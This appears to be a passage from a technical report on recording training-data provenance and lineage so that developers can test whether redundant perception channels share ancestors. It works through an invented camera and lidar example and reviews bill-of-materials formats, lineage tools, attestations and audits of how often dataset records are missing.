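|---|---|---|---|
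| Name | A2 | B1 | Nothing |
| Description | Private training data for a pedestrian detector | Private training data for a pedestrian detector | Purpose |
| Content | 400,000 color images with boxes | 120,000 lidar sweeps with boxes | Type of label |
| Identifier | Address in the camera team's archive | Address in the lidar team's archive | Nothing |
| Hash | 91f3… | 4ac7… | Nothing |
| Provenance | Camera team's recordings. V1 labeled them by hand. | Lidar team's recordings and a purchase. V2 labeled the recordings by hand, partly from a model's drafts. | Nothing |
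| Statistical properties | Average of 1.8 pedestrians per image | Average of 1.3 pedestrians per sweep | Nothing |
| Sensitivity | Faces and license plates | No personal data | Nothing |
| Dependency relationship | Derived from A1. BoxTool 4. | BoxTool 4 | BoxTool 4 |
| License | Internal use | Internal use, plus the supplier's terms | Type of license |

The comparison shows one shared ancestor, the labeling program. This is useful because an engineer can check the program for errors that would affect both datasets. Software bills of materials have always listed this kind of component. The camera team's bill lists A1 but the lidar team's does not, and neither lists workforce W or any guideline.

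A more thorough lidar team could list the model that drafted the labels as a separate component, with a "trainedOn" link to A1. A search from B1 would then lead through the drafting model to A1, which is also in the camera team's bill. This requires a bill of materials for the drafting model, and quite possibly nobody wrote one if the model was an internal tool trained years ago.

Workforce W could appear only in free text, if V2 disclosed the subcontract and both teams mentioned W by the same name in their labeling steps.

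SPDX can list individual files, so each team could enter every version of its guideline as a file with a hash. The hashes of G-A v2 and G-B would still differ, because G-B is an edited version of G-A v2. A recorded link from G-B to G-A v2 would show the connection, but the lidar team would have to think of adding it.

The bill of materials needs to list the labelers and guideline for the 20,000 purchased sweeps as "unknown". Software that compares bills has to handle this value separately. If only one bill contained it, a simple text comparison would find no match and fail to flag the missing information. If both did, it would report that the two datasets had the same labeler.

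### Evidence on adoption and accuracy

Most of the evidence from Rajbahadur and colleagues concerns whether SPDX has fields for the information people want. They extracted 46 requirements from eight studies, organized around six use cases that a group convened by CISA set out in June 2025, and found a suitable field for every one. They then presented the result to that group, in a meeting with 12 participants, and to the SPDX working group, in a meeting with four. The reviewers were broadly positive but said that a line-by-line check would need more time.

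A trial at a large multinational software company, from June to September 2024, came closer to actual use. The bill of materials covered everything in the company's ethics and legal checklists for AI development, and it could supply 60% of the fields in a model card. For models from other companies, automatic collection from websites and online interfaces filled 40% of the bill's fields. An assessor is likely to need the most help with these outside models, and someone would have to research the remaining fields by hand.

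The 40% figure measures how many fields were filled in, not how accurate their contents were. A tool that copies a publisher's web page also copies its omissions. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more than 60% of the models and 70% of the datasets on Hugging Face lacked a complete card. They also note that ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two long-used image datasets, do not fully disclose their sources. A bill of materials for a model trained on either can therefore name the dataset accurately without tracing all of its images to their sources.

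None of these checks compared a finished bill with an independent reconstruction of what had happened to the data. An auditor could make this comparison by tracing a few hundred training examples through contracts and work logs and counting how often the bill matched those records. Until someone does this for a range of developers, an assessor has little basis for estimating how often an entry is wrong or missing.

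In 2025 and 2026, interest from standards bodies and governments exceeded use by developers. The G7 set out its idea in June 2025 and finished the elements within a year, while OWASP published its guide and SPDX 3.0 went to ISO. These efforts are recent enough that low adoption would be unsurprising. Rajbahadur and colleagues want SPDX to work with Croissant, which many datasets on Hugging Face already use, rather than replace it.

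### Fields too coarse for an independence claim

An assessor could reasonably object that these formats omit the most important facts. Two channels can share a workforce and a guideline even though the only common entry in their bills of materials is a labeling program. A developer could present the two bills as evidence that the channels are separate, which would be worse than having no bills.

The formats were designed for purposes that can be handled one system at a time, rather than for showing that redundant channels are independent. The G7 working group says the goal is to help secure AI systems and their supply chains through transparency and traceability. CISA's group listed regulatory compliance, vulnerabilities and incidents, intellectual property, risks from third-party and open-source models, and managing a model over its lifetime. In a typical security search, an analyst checks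 whether a product contains a component already known to be compromised, and the identity of a labeler rarely helps with that.

A gap in the records also does less harm to a search for security flaws than to a claim that channels are independent. If a bill of materials omits one component out of a thousand, an analyst can still find flaws in the other 999, but the omitted component may be an ancestor that the channels share.

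Rajbahadur and colleagues also defend coarse fields on practical grounds. Drafts that tried to capture everything met resistance because most organizations do not keep such detailed records. The researchers estimate that a comprehensive bill for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes, making it impractical to produce and maintain. They replaced a proposed catalog of biases with one field, "knownBias", for biases that someone has already documented. In the invented example, the rule to skip people sitting on the ground would appear there only if the team had recognized it as a problem, and by then the team would probably have corrected the labels.

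This defense is convincing for a format that thousands of companies are meant to adopt, but less so for a safety case. The developer of a redundant system chooses to claim independence, can do much less testing as a result, and needs the extra detail for only two channels. Several gigabytes of records are also small compared with the driving footage that a company like Mobileye stores. The expensive part is finding out who labeled what, and the developer has to do that whatever the format if the claim depends on the answer.

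SPDX profiles let a field extend the standard without changing it for everyone else, and the new safety profile in the 3.1 candidate might be a suitable place for labelers and guidelines. The G7 working group also expects some industries to need further elements. It cautions that a bill of materials does not secure a supply chain by itself, and that companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. An independence claim needs a different tool, one that follows the links in two bills until it finds a common ancestor or reaches the end of the records.

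## Lineage graphs and the search for shared ancestors

A lineage graph is a set of records linking each dataset, set of labels and model to whatever it came from. Developers can write one by hand, but software can build much of it by logging every processing step as it runs. A program can then follow the links back from two models to look for shared ancestors.

### Entities, activities and agents

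Croissant 1.1 adopted a provenance vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines the vocabulary's three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or running program that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work.

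In the invented example of camera and lidar channels, the labeling of dataset A1 is an activity that used camera frames and generated labels, and both the frames and the labels are entities. Workforce W is an agent associated with the activity, and a delegation link shows that W acted on behalf of vendor V1. The guideline, G-A v2, is what W3C calls a plan, an entity that sets out the steps an agent intends to follow. Because a plan is an entity, it can have its own history, so the lidar team's guideline G-B can have a link back to G-A v2.

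If an activity uses one entity and produces another, the second doesn't necessarily derive from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a lidar engineer might open A1 to see how its boxes look and copy nothing. W3C lets whoever writes the record decide whether a derivation took place. An assessor should follow both derivation links and links through activities, then rule out false ancestors, because missing a real ancestor is worse than flagging a false one.

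The search also has to follow some links that W3C does not classify as influence. If two datasets contain the same frame, only their membership links lead to it. If a customer converts a dataset and renames it, the only connection to the original may be an "alternate" link, which joins two entries that describe the same thing.

A missing link in a lineage record proves little, because a record can be correct without being complete. One W3C example is a collection with three known members that may have others. A developer who wants a "disjoint" verdict therefore has to add a statement that the record's lists are complete, and someone has to take responsibility for that statement.

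### What pipeline tools record

Machine-learning teams usually collect lineage with tools built into their data pipelines. One of these is OpenLineage, an open-source project that standardizes lineage collection across data tools (Le Dem, *Extending OpenLineage with Facets*). OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines the three parts of a record. A job is a process that reads or writes data, a run is one execution of the job, and a dataset is usually a database table, a stored file or a directory. When a run starts or finishes, the software sends an event that can list the run's inputs and outputs. A separate program combines the events from many jobs into a graph.

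OpenLineage names a dataset after its physical location, so a copy stored elsewhere has a different name. The graph connects the copy to the original only if the job that copied it sent lineage events. If an engineer carries a folder to another team on a portable disk, the graph won't link that team's copy to the original.

A job with several inputs and outputs can also add false connections to a lineage graph. Suppose a company cleans its camera frames and lidar sweeps in a single nightly job. If the software links every output to every input, both cleaned datasets will appear to come from both sets of raw recordings, and an assessor will find shared ancestors that aren't real. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* (documentation for version 1.53.0) describes an extension that avoids this by listing only the inputs that fed each output, down to individual fields if necessary.

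TensorFlow's *ML Metadata* documents a library for Google's machine-learning software. The library records an event whenever a pipeline step, called an execution, uses or produces a dataset or model, called an artifact. A program can trace a model back to all its recorded inputs or list every model trained on a given dataset. TensorFlow suggests using the second search to mark models that learned from bad data. It is also a quick way to check one suspected ancestor, such as A1.

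According to Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*, the pipeline system uses the library of that name to connect separate runs that share an artifact. This helps if both channels' teams use one metadata store, but if two companies keep separate stores, each has only its own part of the graph. The library's server also keeps no records between calls unless someone configures a permanent database.

DVC (Data Version Control) keeps a small text file with a hash for each data file or directory. For a directory, it hashes every file inside and then the resulting list. An assessor who has the lists for both channels can find identical images even if the directories have different names. If a team imports data from another DVC project, the record includes that project's address and the exact version. The format has a field for a short description, such as "Cats and dogs dataset", but none for a labeler or a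 guideline. DVC uses the MD5 algorithm for local files but relies on the storage provider's own identifier for many cloud files, so the recorded values for two copies of the same image may not match.

| System | Unit of data | Labelers and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Anything, including a single label | Agents and plans |
| OpenLineage | Table, stored file or directory, optionally a field | Only through a custom extension |
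| ML Metadata | Whatever developers register, such as a dataset or model | Only through custom properties |
| DVC | Single file | Only as free text |

The size of the recorded unit affects what a developer can do with the result. If the whole lidar dataset, B1, is one node in the graph, the model that drafted labels for 30,000 of its sweeps appears as an ancestor of all 120,000. The assessor can see a connection, but the developer can't tell which sweeps to remove.

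Recording the lineage of each label would solve this, and an ordinary database could store the records. At the averages in the invented bills of materials, 1.8 pedestrians per frame and 1.3 per sweep, the two channels have about 876,000 boxes. Linking each box to its image, labeler, guideline version, tool and batch would take about 4.4 million entries. The information is harder to obtain than to store, because vendors and subcontractors hold much of it.

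### The search

The comparison of two channels has five steps:

1. Build a graph for each channel, starting from the exact file of the deployed model. Add links to its training data and starting weights, and from there to sources, labels, labelers, guidelines and tools. Give everything that has several names a single identifier.
2. Collect the ancestors of each model. Follow every link back, note each new ancestor and its distance from the model, and continue until the links run out or the search reaches an agreed depth.
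3. Intersect the two sets. Anything in both is a shared ancestor.
4. List the paths that lead from each model to each shared ancestor, with the data that each path affects.
5. Mark every branch that ends without a record.

The last step needs care because a branch can end either at a real starting point, such as a recording session by the company's own drivers, or at a gap in the records, such as a purchased folder without documents. The two look the same in the graph because neither has any further links. Developers should therefore mark the real starting points explicitly, and the program should treat every other ending as a gap.

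Collecting ancestors is fast because the program follows each link only once. Listing paths can take much longer. If a dataset has had 20 releases, and each one after the first used the previous release in two ways, about half a million paths lead from the latest release back to the first. The shortest path for each batch of data is usually enough to start an investigation.

Computer scientists have already built this kind of search for cloud services. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes an application provider that stores its data with two storage companies for safety, without knowing that both buy their network connections from the same supplier. The business relationships that would reveal the supplier are confidential, as is V2's subcontract with workforce W. In *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014), Zhai, Chen and colleagues proposed a system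 that collects the dependencies of redundant cloud services and looks for shared components before a failure occurs. They tested it on network, hardware and software dependencies in three case studies.

Two companies that each supply one channel may also refuse to show each other their records. Exchanging hashed names would not protect them, because there are so few labeling firms that either company could hash every likely name and look for matches. Cryptographic protocols for private set intersection let two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. These protocols still depend on both companies using identical identifiers. They also do not reveal the paths from a shared entry to each channel, so after a match both companies have to open some of their records to the assessor.

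### The result for the invented channels

The table shows what this search finds at each depth for the invented channels. It counts a subcontractor as one step behind the vendor that hired it, and it leaves out BoxTool 4, the labeling program, which the two bills of materials already showed was shared.

| Depth | New ancestors of channel A | New ancestors of channel B | Shared so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
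| 1 | A2 | B1 | None | Disjoint to depth 1 |
| 2 | A1, V1, G-A v3 | V2, G-B, draft labels, and a gap for the purchased sweeps | None | Unknown |
| 3 | W, G-A v2 | W, G-A v2, drafting model | W, G-A v2 | Shared |
| 4 | None | A1 | W, G-A v2, A1 | Shared |
| 5 | None | V1 | W, G-A v2, A1, V1 | Shared |

A company that stopped after one step could truthfully report that its channels were "disjoint to depth 1", but a reader who overlooked "to depth 1" would wrongly conclude that they shared no ancestors. The second step finds no match either, but it shows that nobody recorded who labeled the 20,000 purchased sweeps, so the verdict becomes "unknown". The search finds the shared workforce and guideline only at the third step.

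The paths show what the company would have to change to remove a shared ancestor. The only path from channel B to A1 runs through the draft labels and the model that drew them. V1 is connected to channel B only through A1, since it labeled A1 but none of the lidar data. If the company drops the 30,000 pre-labeled sweeps and retrains channel B, A1 and V1 are no longer shared ancestors. W and G-A v2 still are, because V2 sent the other 70,000 sweeps to W and labeled them under G-B.

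Having different workers label those 70,000 sweeps again, under a guideline written from scratch, would remove W and G-A v2 as well. The overall verdict would then be "unknown" rather than "disjoint", because the 20,000 purchased sweeps could still have come from W or any other source that channel A used. The purchased sweeps would also make up 22% of channel B's smaller dataset, up from 17%.

Small omissions in the records can distort this result. W3C lets a delegation link name the activity it applies to, but doesn't require it. Suppose the record states only that W acted on behalf of V1, without limiting this to the camera work. A search from channel B would reach W and follow the link to V1. V1 would remain on the list of shared ancestors after the company dropped the pre-labeled sweeps, although V1 had no part in labeling the rest.

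### Which shared ancestors matter

A shared ancestor can cause a joint failure only if it contains a mistake, the mistake survives every step on the way to both models, and both models learn it strongly enough to fail on the same inputs.

Even if an editor had deleted G-B's old rule to skip people sitting on the ground, the rule could still have reached channel B through the draft labels. If V2's correctors added 80% of the seated people missing from the drafts, the other 20% would remain unmarked in a quarter of channel B's sweeps. That would be about 5% of the seated people in its data, assuming they appeared equally often in all sweeps and not counting any missing from the purchased ones. A model may well learn to detect seated people despite that gap. With the rule still in G-B, nearly all the seated people in the 100,000 sweeps would be unmarked, and the model would learn to ignore them.

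The benefit of voting depends on how strongly the errors are related. *VStress* (2026) simulated majority votes among five checks of the same item, holding the error rate of a single check constant. With independent errors, voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) by 11 percentage points. With a common cause in the prompt, the gain was 5 points, so a common cause can remove about half the benefit of redundancy. When the errors were deliberately aligned, voting lowered balanced accuracy by about 1 point. The researchers chose the strength of each kind of dependence, so these figures do not predict the effect of a real shared guideline.

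An assessor needs a way to rank shared ancestors, because a long list is hard to investigate all at once. Automatic records make the list longer because they also include trivial items. For example, ML Metadata can show which version of TensorFlow created a model, and two channels could easily share the same version.

Ancestors can first be ranked by how much of each channel's data they touched. A mistake defeats the pair only if both models learn it, so the smaller of the two shares matters most. In the table below, A1 is assumed to have 150,000 of channel A's 400,000 frames.

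| Shared ancestor | Share of channel A's data | Share of channel B's data | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce W | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Guideline G-A v2 | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Dataset A1 | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Vendor V1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

These figures include indirect effects. W labeled 70,000 of the lidar sweeps itself and influenced another 30,000 through the drafting model, which learned from W's labels. G-A v2 affected the newer frames of A2 only through its revision, G-A v3. Because v3 omits the seated-person rule, that rule affects at most 37.5% of channel A's data, although the guideline as a whole affects all of it. The ranking excludes the unrecorded sweeps, 17% of channel B's data, because their ancestors are unknown.

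Ranking ancestors by how much data they touched can hide one that touched only a few examples of something important. Suppose every wheelchair user in channel B's data appears in the pre-labeled sweeps. A1 then touched 25% of the data but all the examples of wheelchair users, so it should rank near the top for that hazard. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of object or scene that matters to the safety case.

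Reliability engineers use a similar idea to decide which combinations of failures to examine. Wright's (2015) lecture slides on the work of Zhai and colleagues, *Heading off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, define a risk group as a set of components that can cause an outage if all of them fail at the same time. A shared ancestor is like a risk group with one member, because a single mistake in it can reach both channels. Two unrelated guidelines form a group of two, since both would need to contain the same omission for both channels to fail. The comparison is imperfect because a broken network supplier disconnects both storage companies completely, while a flawed guideline makes the models fail only on certain inputs.

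### Signed records

An assessor has to trust whoever supplied the graph. Software developers address a similar problem with attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was produced. In the open framework in-toto, the person or program that carries out a step signs a list of hashes of its input and output files. The project's owner separately signs a plan that lists the required steps and who may perform them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the process that produces such records. Its first build level requires a record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to resist tampering by its own users.

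Matching hashes between steps makes gaps easier to notice. If the company requires an attestation for every training input, the 20,000 purchased sweeps immediately show up as a gap, because no earlier step has an output with their hashes.

*Atlas* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning pipelines. A program hashes the inputs and outputs of each step, runs the step's code in a protected environment on the processor, and signs a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back as far as the verifier's policy requires. The system keeps the records in a log where operators can add entries but cannot change old ones without detection.

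In preliminary tests on two kinds of language model, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, and caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50%. The figures are encouraging, but the tests were small, and support for attesting work on graphics processors was still limited. The tests also did not measure the overhead of attesting human labeling.

Atlas records every operation in the pipeline, which is meant to deal with data producers who leave dependencies out of their declarations. This works for files that pass through the pipeline. If a vendor sends finished labels from outside, Atlas can show that the labels arrived and that nobody changed them afterward, but not who made them.

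*TAIBOM*, which Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2025, describes the Trusted AI Bill of Materials. Its entries for training data, code, configuration and model weights are hashed, versioned and signed, with links that let a reader trace a finished system back to its data. The researchers compare it favorably with SPDX and CycloneDX, which they say lack such cryptographic links. They do not report what it costs to run or how much of a real project's lineage it captures.

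Safronov and colleagues stress that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the guarantees depend on honest dataset providers and reliable signing authorities. An employee of V2 could sign a statement that V2 labeled the sweeps. The signature would be valid and the statement would match the contract, but it would omit workforce W. If V2 disclosed the subcontract later, someone would have to withdraw the old attestation and repeat the search. The researchers leave the question of how to withdraw attestations to future work.

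They also suggest signing only a sample of the data when a dataset is too large to sign in full. A sample can reveal widespread tampering, but it's a poor way to look for overlap between channels. Suppose two datasets have 1,000 frames in common and each developer signs a random 1% of its files. Each shared frame has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both samples, so the chance of finding even one match is about 10%. A full list of SHA-256 hashes for the invented channels' 520,000 files would take up only about 17 megabytes. The slow part is reading the data to compute the hashes, which takes about 12 days for a petabyte at one gigabyte per second, but many computers can share the work.

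### Events outside the tools

Some labeling instructions never pass through a pipeline. For example, a labeler might ask a supervisor in a chat whether to mark people inside a bus shelter, and the supervisor might say to skip them because the glass makes the boxes hard to draw. The written guideline does not change, so its version number and hash stay the same. If the same supervisor runs W's work for both vendors, the rule affects both channels' labels.

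A lineage graph would still show that both channels used W, even though the rule is missing. The workforce is therefore worth recording as well as the guideline, because a shared workforce may bring the same unwritten habits to both channels. PROV can also represent an influence whose content is unknown. Its communication link connects two activities when one used something the other produced, without specifying what. The developer could add such a link between the camera labeling and the lidar labeling if the same people moved from one to the other.

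Inconsistent names are a more common problem. W3C treats two entries as the same only if they have the same identifier. Suppose V1's records call workforce W "Site 7", while V2's subcontract uses W's registered name. The search still lists Site 7 as a shared ancestor, because channel B also reaches it through the draft labels, A1 and V1. But if the company drops the pre-labeled sweeps, Site 7 disappears from the list, and only G-A v2 remains. The company would seem to have solved its workforce problem, although W labeled most of the remaining sweeps.

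An "alternate" link between the two names would prevent this, but someone has to discover that both names refer to the same workforce. The assessor could compare addresses and the periods when each group worked or, if both vendors' logs use the same system of labeler codes, look for codes that appear in both.

Two parties may also give different accounts of the same work. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for PROV, a record is someone's account of events, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. W3C handles this with the bundle, a named set of records that has its own provenance, including who wrote it and when. V2's bundle might contain the subcontract, while the lidar team's bundle contains only the contract with V2. A program can merge the two bundles to get the complete path to W, and the assessor can still check which party vouched for each link.

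Bundles are particularly useful for records rebuilt after the work was finished. Some rebuilding carries little risk. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, a tool that extracts structured lineage from common machine-learning software. If the tool works from logs written during the project, it only translates existing records into a searchable form.

Filling the gaps from memory, old emails or a language model's guesses is much less reliable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* says that a model may help recover part of a missing lineage, but warns of hallucination and confirmation bias. A developer that needs to claim independence has a reason to favor a reconstruction in which the channels are separate. The assessor should therefore require stronger support for rebuilt evidence that channels are separate than for rebuilt evidence that they share an ancestor. An old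 invoice from W to V2 is enough to establish a shared workforce. A list of labelers that V2 compiled three years later and that names nobody from W does not establish a separate workforce unless payroll or work logs from the time support it.

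## How much provenance is recorded, and why so much is missing

When a developer checks two lineages for shared ancestors, a missing record can make the result "unknown". Researchers have counted how often such records are missing from public datasets, scientific papers and the disclosures of large AI companies. Their samples include few, if any, private datasets built for safety-critical products, so the counts describe common practice but can't predict the result for a particular pair of channels.

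### Tracing 1,858 text datasets

In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023; journal version 2024), Mahari, Chen and colleagues describe what they believed was the most extensive public audit of its kind. Legal and machine-learning experts traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used to teach language models to follow instructions. For each dataset, they recorded the original sources of the text, the institutions that created the dataset, and its license.

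Annotators first recorded the license listed for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a catalog of research. They then searched the dataset's paper, repository and hosting pages for a license that its makers had given to the data itself. GitHub listed no license for 72% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and Hugging Face for 69%. After the search, the annotators still had no license for 31%. They found one for about two thirds of the datasets that GitHub or Hugging Face listed without a license, so a blank field on a website often means only that nobody copied the information there.

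The licenses listed on the sites were often wrong. Hugging Face listed a license for 569 of the datasets, but only 260 (46%) matched the researchers' category. Of the 462 datasets that the site listed as open to commercial use, 122 were licensed only for noncommercial or academic use. The researchers suggest that uploaders often mistook the license on a repository's code for a license on the data. A wrong entry is worse than a blank one for an independence claim, because two lineages that share a source can look disjoint if one of them names it incorrectly.

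These rates are for licenses, and the audit did not measure how often datasets come with records of their labelers or labeling guidelines. Those records are probably missing more often, because guidelines are usually internal documents and the people who followed them rarely appear in any public record. Licenses are short, public and meant to be found, and hosting sites have a field for them. The audit also covered only text, so it is weak evidence about camera and lidar data.

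### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, checked all 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 for dataset cards and found that 71.5% had no card or an empty one. Two researchers then read a random sample of 321 of the other cards. Only 12% described the people who had labeled the data, and 18% described who had produced the source material.

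About 3% of all the datasets have a card that describes their labelers. This is a lower bound on the share with any such description, because some developers document their data on GitHub or in a paper.

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, repeated the count with 24,065 datasets in March 2023. They found that 30.9% had a card with any text, up slightly from 28.5% eight months earlier, although the number of datasets had more than tripled. These datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections that Hugging Face recommends, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

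Even well-known datasets may have poor provenance records. Yang and colleagues automatically matched section titles and checked only for text beneath them, so a card with one vague sentence about labeling would pass. The section on how the dataset was created, where labelers should be described, received little attention at every level of popularity. Both counts are also old. Hugging Face now hosts hundreds of thousands of datasets, and the figures may have changed since 2023.

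### Labelers and instructions in research papers

*Garbage In, Garbage Out* (Geiger and others, 2019) examined how papers that trained models on Twitter data described their human labeling. Of the papers with a new human-labeled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labelers were, 55% gave the number of labelers, and 11% released the dataset. About 47% gave no information about the labelers' instructions.

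Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, extended the study to medicine, the physical sciences, the social sciences and other fields. They drew 200 papers at random from 25,883 published between 2013 and 2018, and at least four people read each one. They judged that 103 used human labels. In 40 of those, the authors never clearly stated that people had done the labeling, so the readers inferred it from context.

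The readers often disagreed at first, usually because one had overlooked a detail that another had found. They settled each case by discussion and rechecked disputed papers months later, so a finding of "no information" is fairly reliable evidence that the paper doesn't report the information, but not that the authors kept no records.

Labeling instructions are missing in other fields too. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) finds that 76% of recent competitions at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing, did not report theirs. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets for detecting abusive language, identifies 11 works that published their labeling guidelines and another seven that described the labeling extensively. Most of the others gave only generic definitions of the labels with a few examples.

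*Thinking Like an Annotator* (Chang, Ferroni and colleagues, 2023) found missing annotation instructions common enough to propose a method for generating them from a finished dataset. The method selects typical images for each category and pairs them with a text label. The result might help an assessor see how people applied a category, but it can't show whether the guideline's writers copied the category from somewhere else.

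### Large AI companies in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources.

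The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the decline may come from stricter questions, more than half of which were new, and from a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page.

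Companies disclosed least about how they build their models, meeting an average of 9.2 of the 34 criteria on data, computing power and methods. On average, they met 31% of the criteria on acquiring data and 15% of those on its size, languages, subjects and availability. IBM met all 34 criteria, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. An AI agent that searched for public information on six companies found extra material on at most one of the 34 criteria per company, so poor searching probably doesn't explain the low scores.

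Two of the questions are close to what an independence claim needs. One covers the instructions the company gave for producing new human-made data, and the other covers where the workers are, how the company pays them and what protections they have. Both are limited to the five largest sources, so they could miss a shared ancestor in a smaller one. The Index has no question about where the instructions came from or which worker labeled which example. Even IBM's full marks would therefore not establish that one of its models is independent of another company's. Meta received credit for its data-creation instructions in 2024 but not in 2025.

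### Six reasons for missing records

Some records are missing because nobody asked for them at the time. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examines data papers, which researchers publish to describe a dataset. These papers almost always described the equipment used to collect the data. But at least 26% of those on labeled datasets did not mention the labeling infrastructure, and about 41% mentioned no method of checking the labels. The study recommends that journals add explicit questions about labeling, including the guidelines, to their submission rules. Asking may not be enough, though, since the Hugging Face template already has a section for labelers, which most developers left empty in 2022.

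Provenance records can be lost when datasets are repackaged. Mahari and colleagues describe developers who combine hundreds of datasets and cite only the resulting collection. After several rounds of this, they write, the original sources "are often lost or not well known". One of the 44 collections in their audit contains 467 datasets and another 450, and some collections overlap. Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to recover the sources, but the web pages behind 7% of the datasets remained unidentified.

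The recovered sources suggest that shared ancestors are common among language models. About 15% of the datasets drew on Wikipedia. If two developers each chose ten of the datasets at random, there would be about a 64% chance that both had some Wikipedia text, though not necessarily the same articles. OpenAI's terms of use accounted for 12.3% of the licenses, which means many datasets contain text from OpenAI's models. Models from competing companies may therefore have learned from the same generator.

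A third cause is subcontracting. A survey of papers or dataset cards can't show how often labeling vendors pass work to others, because the dataset's authors may not know. The Transparency Index offers indirect evidence that companies lack information held by suppliers. After talking to companies, Wan and colleagues decided to award a point if a company states that it doesn't have the information and names the party that does. Their example is a developer that depends on a cloud provider for its energy figures, but the same rule would suit labeling. If a lidar team wrote "we don't know who labeled these sweeps, but vendor V2 does", an assessor would at least know whom to ask.

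Contracts can also forbid disclosure. The Index has a rule for this too, and generally awards the point if the company is clear about the obligation. That is fair when scoring openness, but an assessor still has no record to compare. Of the 13 companies, only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Labeling vendors have a similar reason to hide their subcontractors, since a customer who learned their names could hire them directly.

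Copyright gives developers a reason to withhold existing records. Wan and colleagues point to lawsuits against several developers, including one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A full list of sources would help an assessor but also anyone looking for grounds to sue. This concern matters most for language models and for base models trained on web data. A company that records its own street footage has less to fear from copyright, though it may still worry about the privacy of the people filmed.

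There is less evidence on staff turnover. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams at Google had lost the knowledge needed to document older datasets, but did not measure how much of this was due to people leaving. Geiger and colleagues' own labeling team began with six students, and only five stayed for a second semester. The researchers could still re-examine disputed papers months later because they had saved every labeler's answers and published their instructions.

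### The developers' case for secrecy

Companies give several reasons for withholding this information. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary in 27 of the Index's 100 answers, citing its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that details of training data could help attackers plant harmful examples, a technique called data poisoning, and that figures on computing power and model design could reveal trade secrets.

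The poisoning argument is somewhat convincing for data collected from the web, because an attacker who knows the sources could alter a page before the next collection. It is much weaker for finished recordings and labels that nobody outside the company can edit. Publishing the name of a labeling firm might still let an attacker try to bribe its workers, and competitors could use a detailed labeling guideline to learn what the company knows about difficult cases.

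IBM's results show that a company can disclose broadly, at least if it sells mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The three highest scorers all sell to businesses, and companies that also serve consumers scored on average less than half as much as those that sell only to businesses.

However, an independence claim doesn't require published records. An assessor can read them under a confidentiality agreement, so a company can keep its labeling contracts private without weakening its safety case. For 59% of the Index's questions on data, computing and methods, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, and some of what they reported would have been hard or impossible for outsiders to find. Low scores therefore reflect what companies publish, and some low-scoring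 companies may still have the records an assessor needs.

### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two sets of duties about training data. The first requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind the Transparency Index covers, to publish a summary of their training content using a template from the EU's AI Office. The template asks for the names of large public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text or images, and information about licensed, user and synthetic data. According to Wan and colleagues, these duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties start on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties took effect.

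The second set applies to high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type. Developers must prepare technical documentation for the authorities that covers where the data came from, how they selected it, and how they labeled it. They do not have to publish it, so it can go into more detail than the public summary. The Act, as adopted in 2024, largely leaves cars and trains to their own sector laws, but future rules under those laws are to take the high-risk requirements into account.

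California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of labels, the collection period, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The law does not cover a model that only detects pedestrians.

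The table compares these duties with the records that an independence claim needs.

| Record | EU public summary | EU high-risk documentation | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording sessions | Partly: collection period | Partly: how the developer obtained the data | Partly: collection period |
| Outside datasets, with release and subset | Partly: names of large public datasets | Partly: origin of the data | Partly: sources or owners |
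| Labeling vendor and workforce | Not asked for | Not asked for by name | Not asked for |
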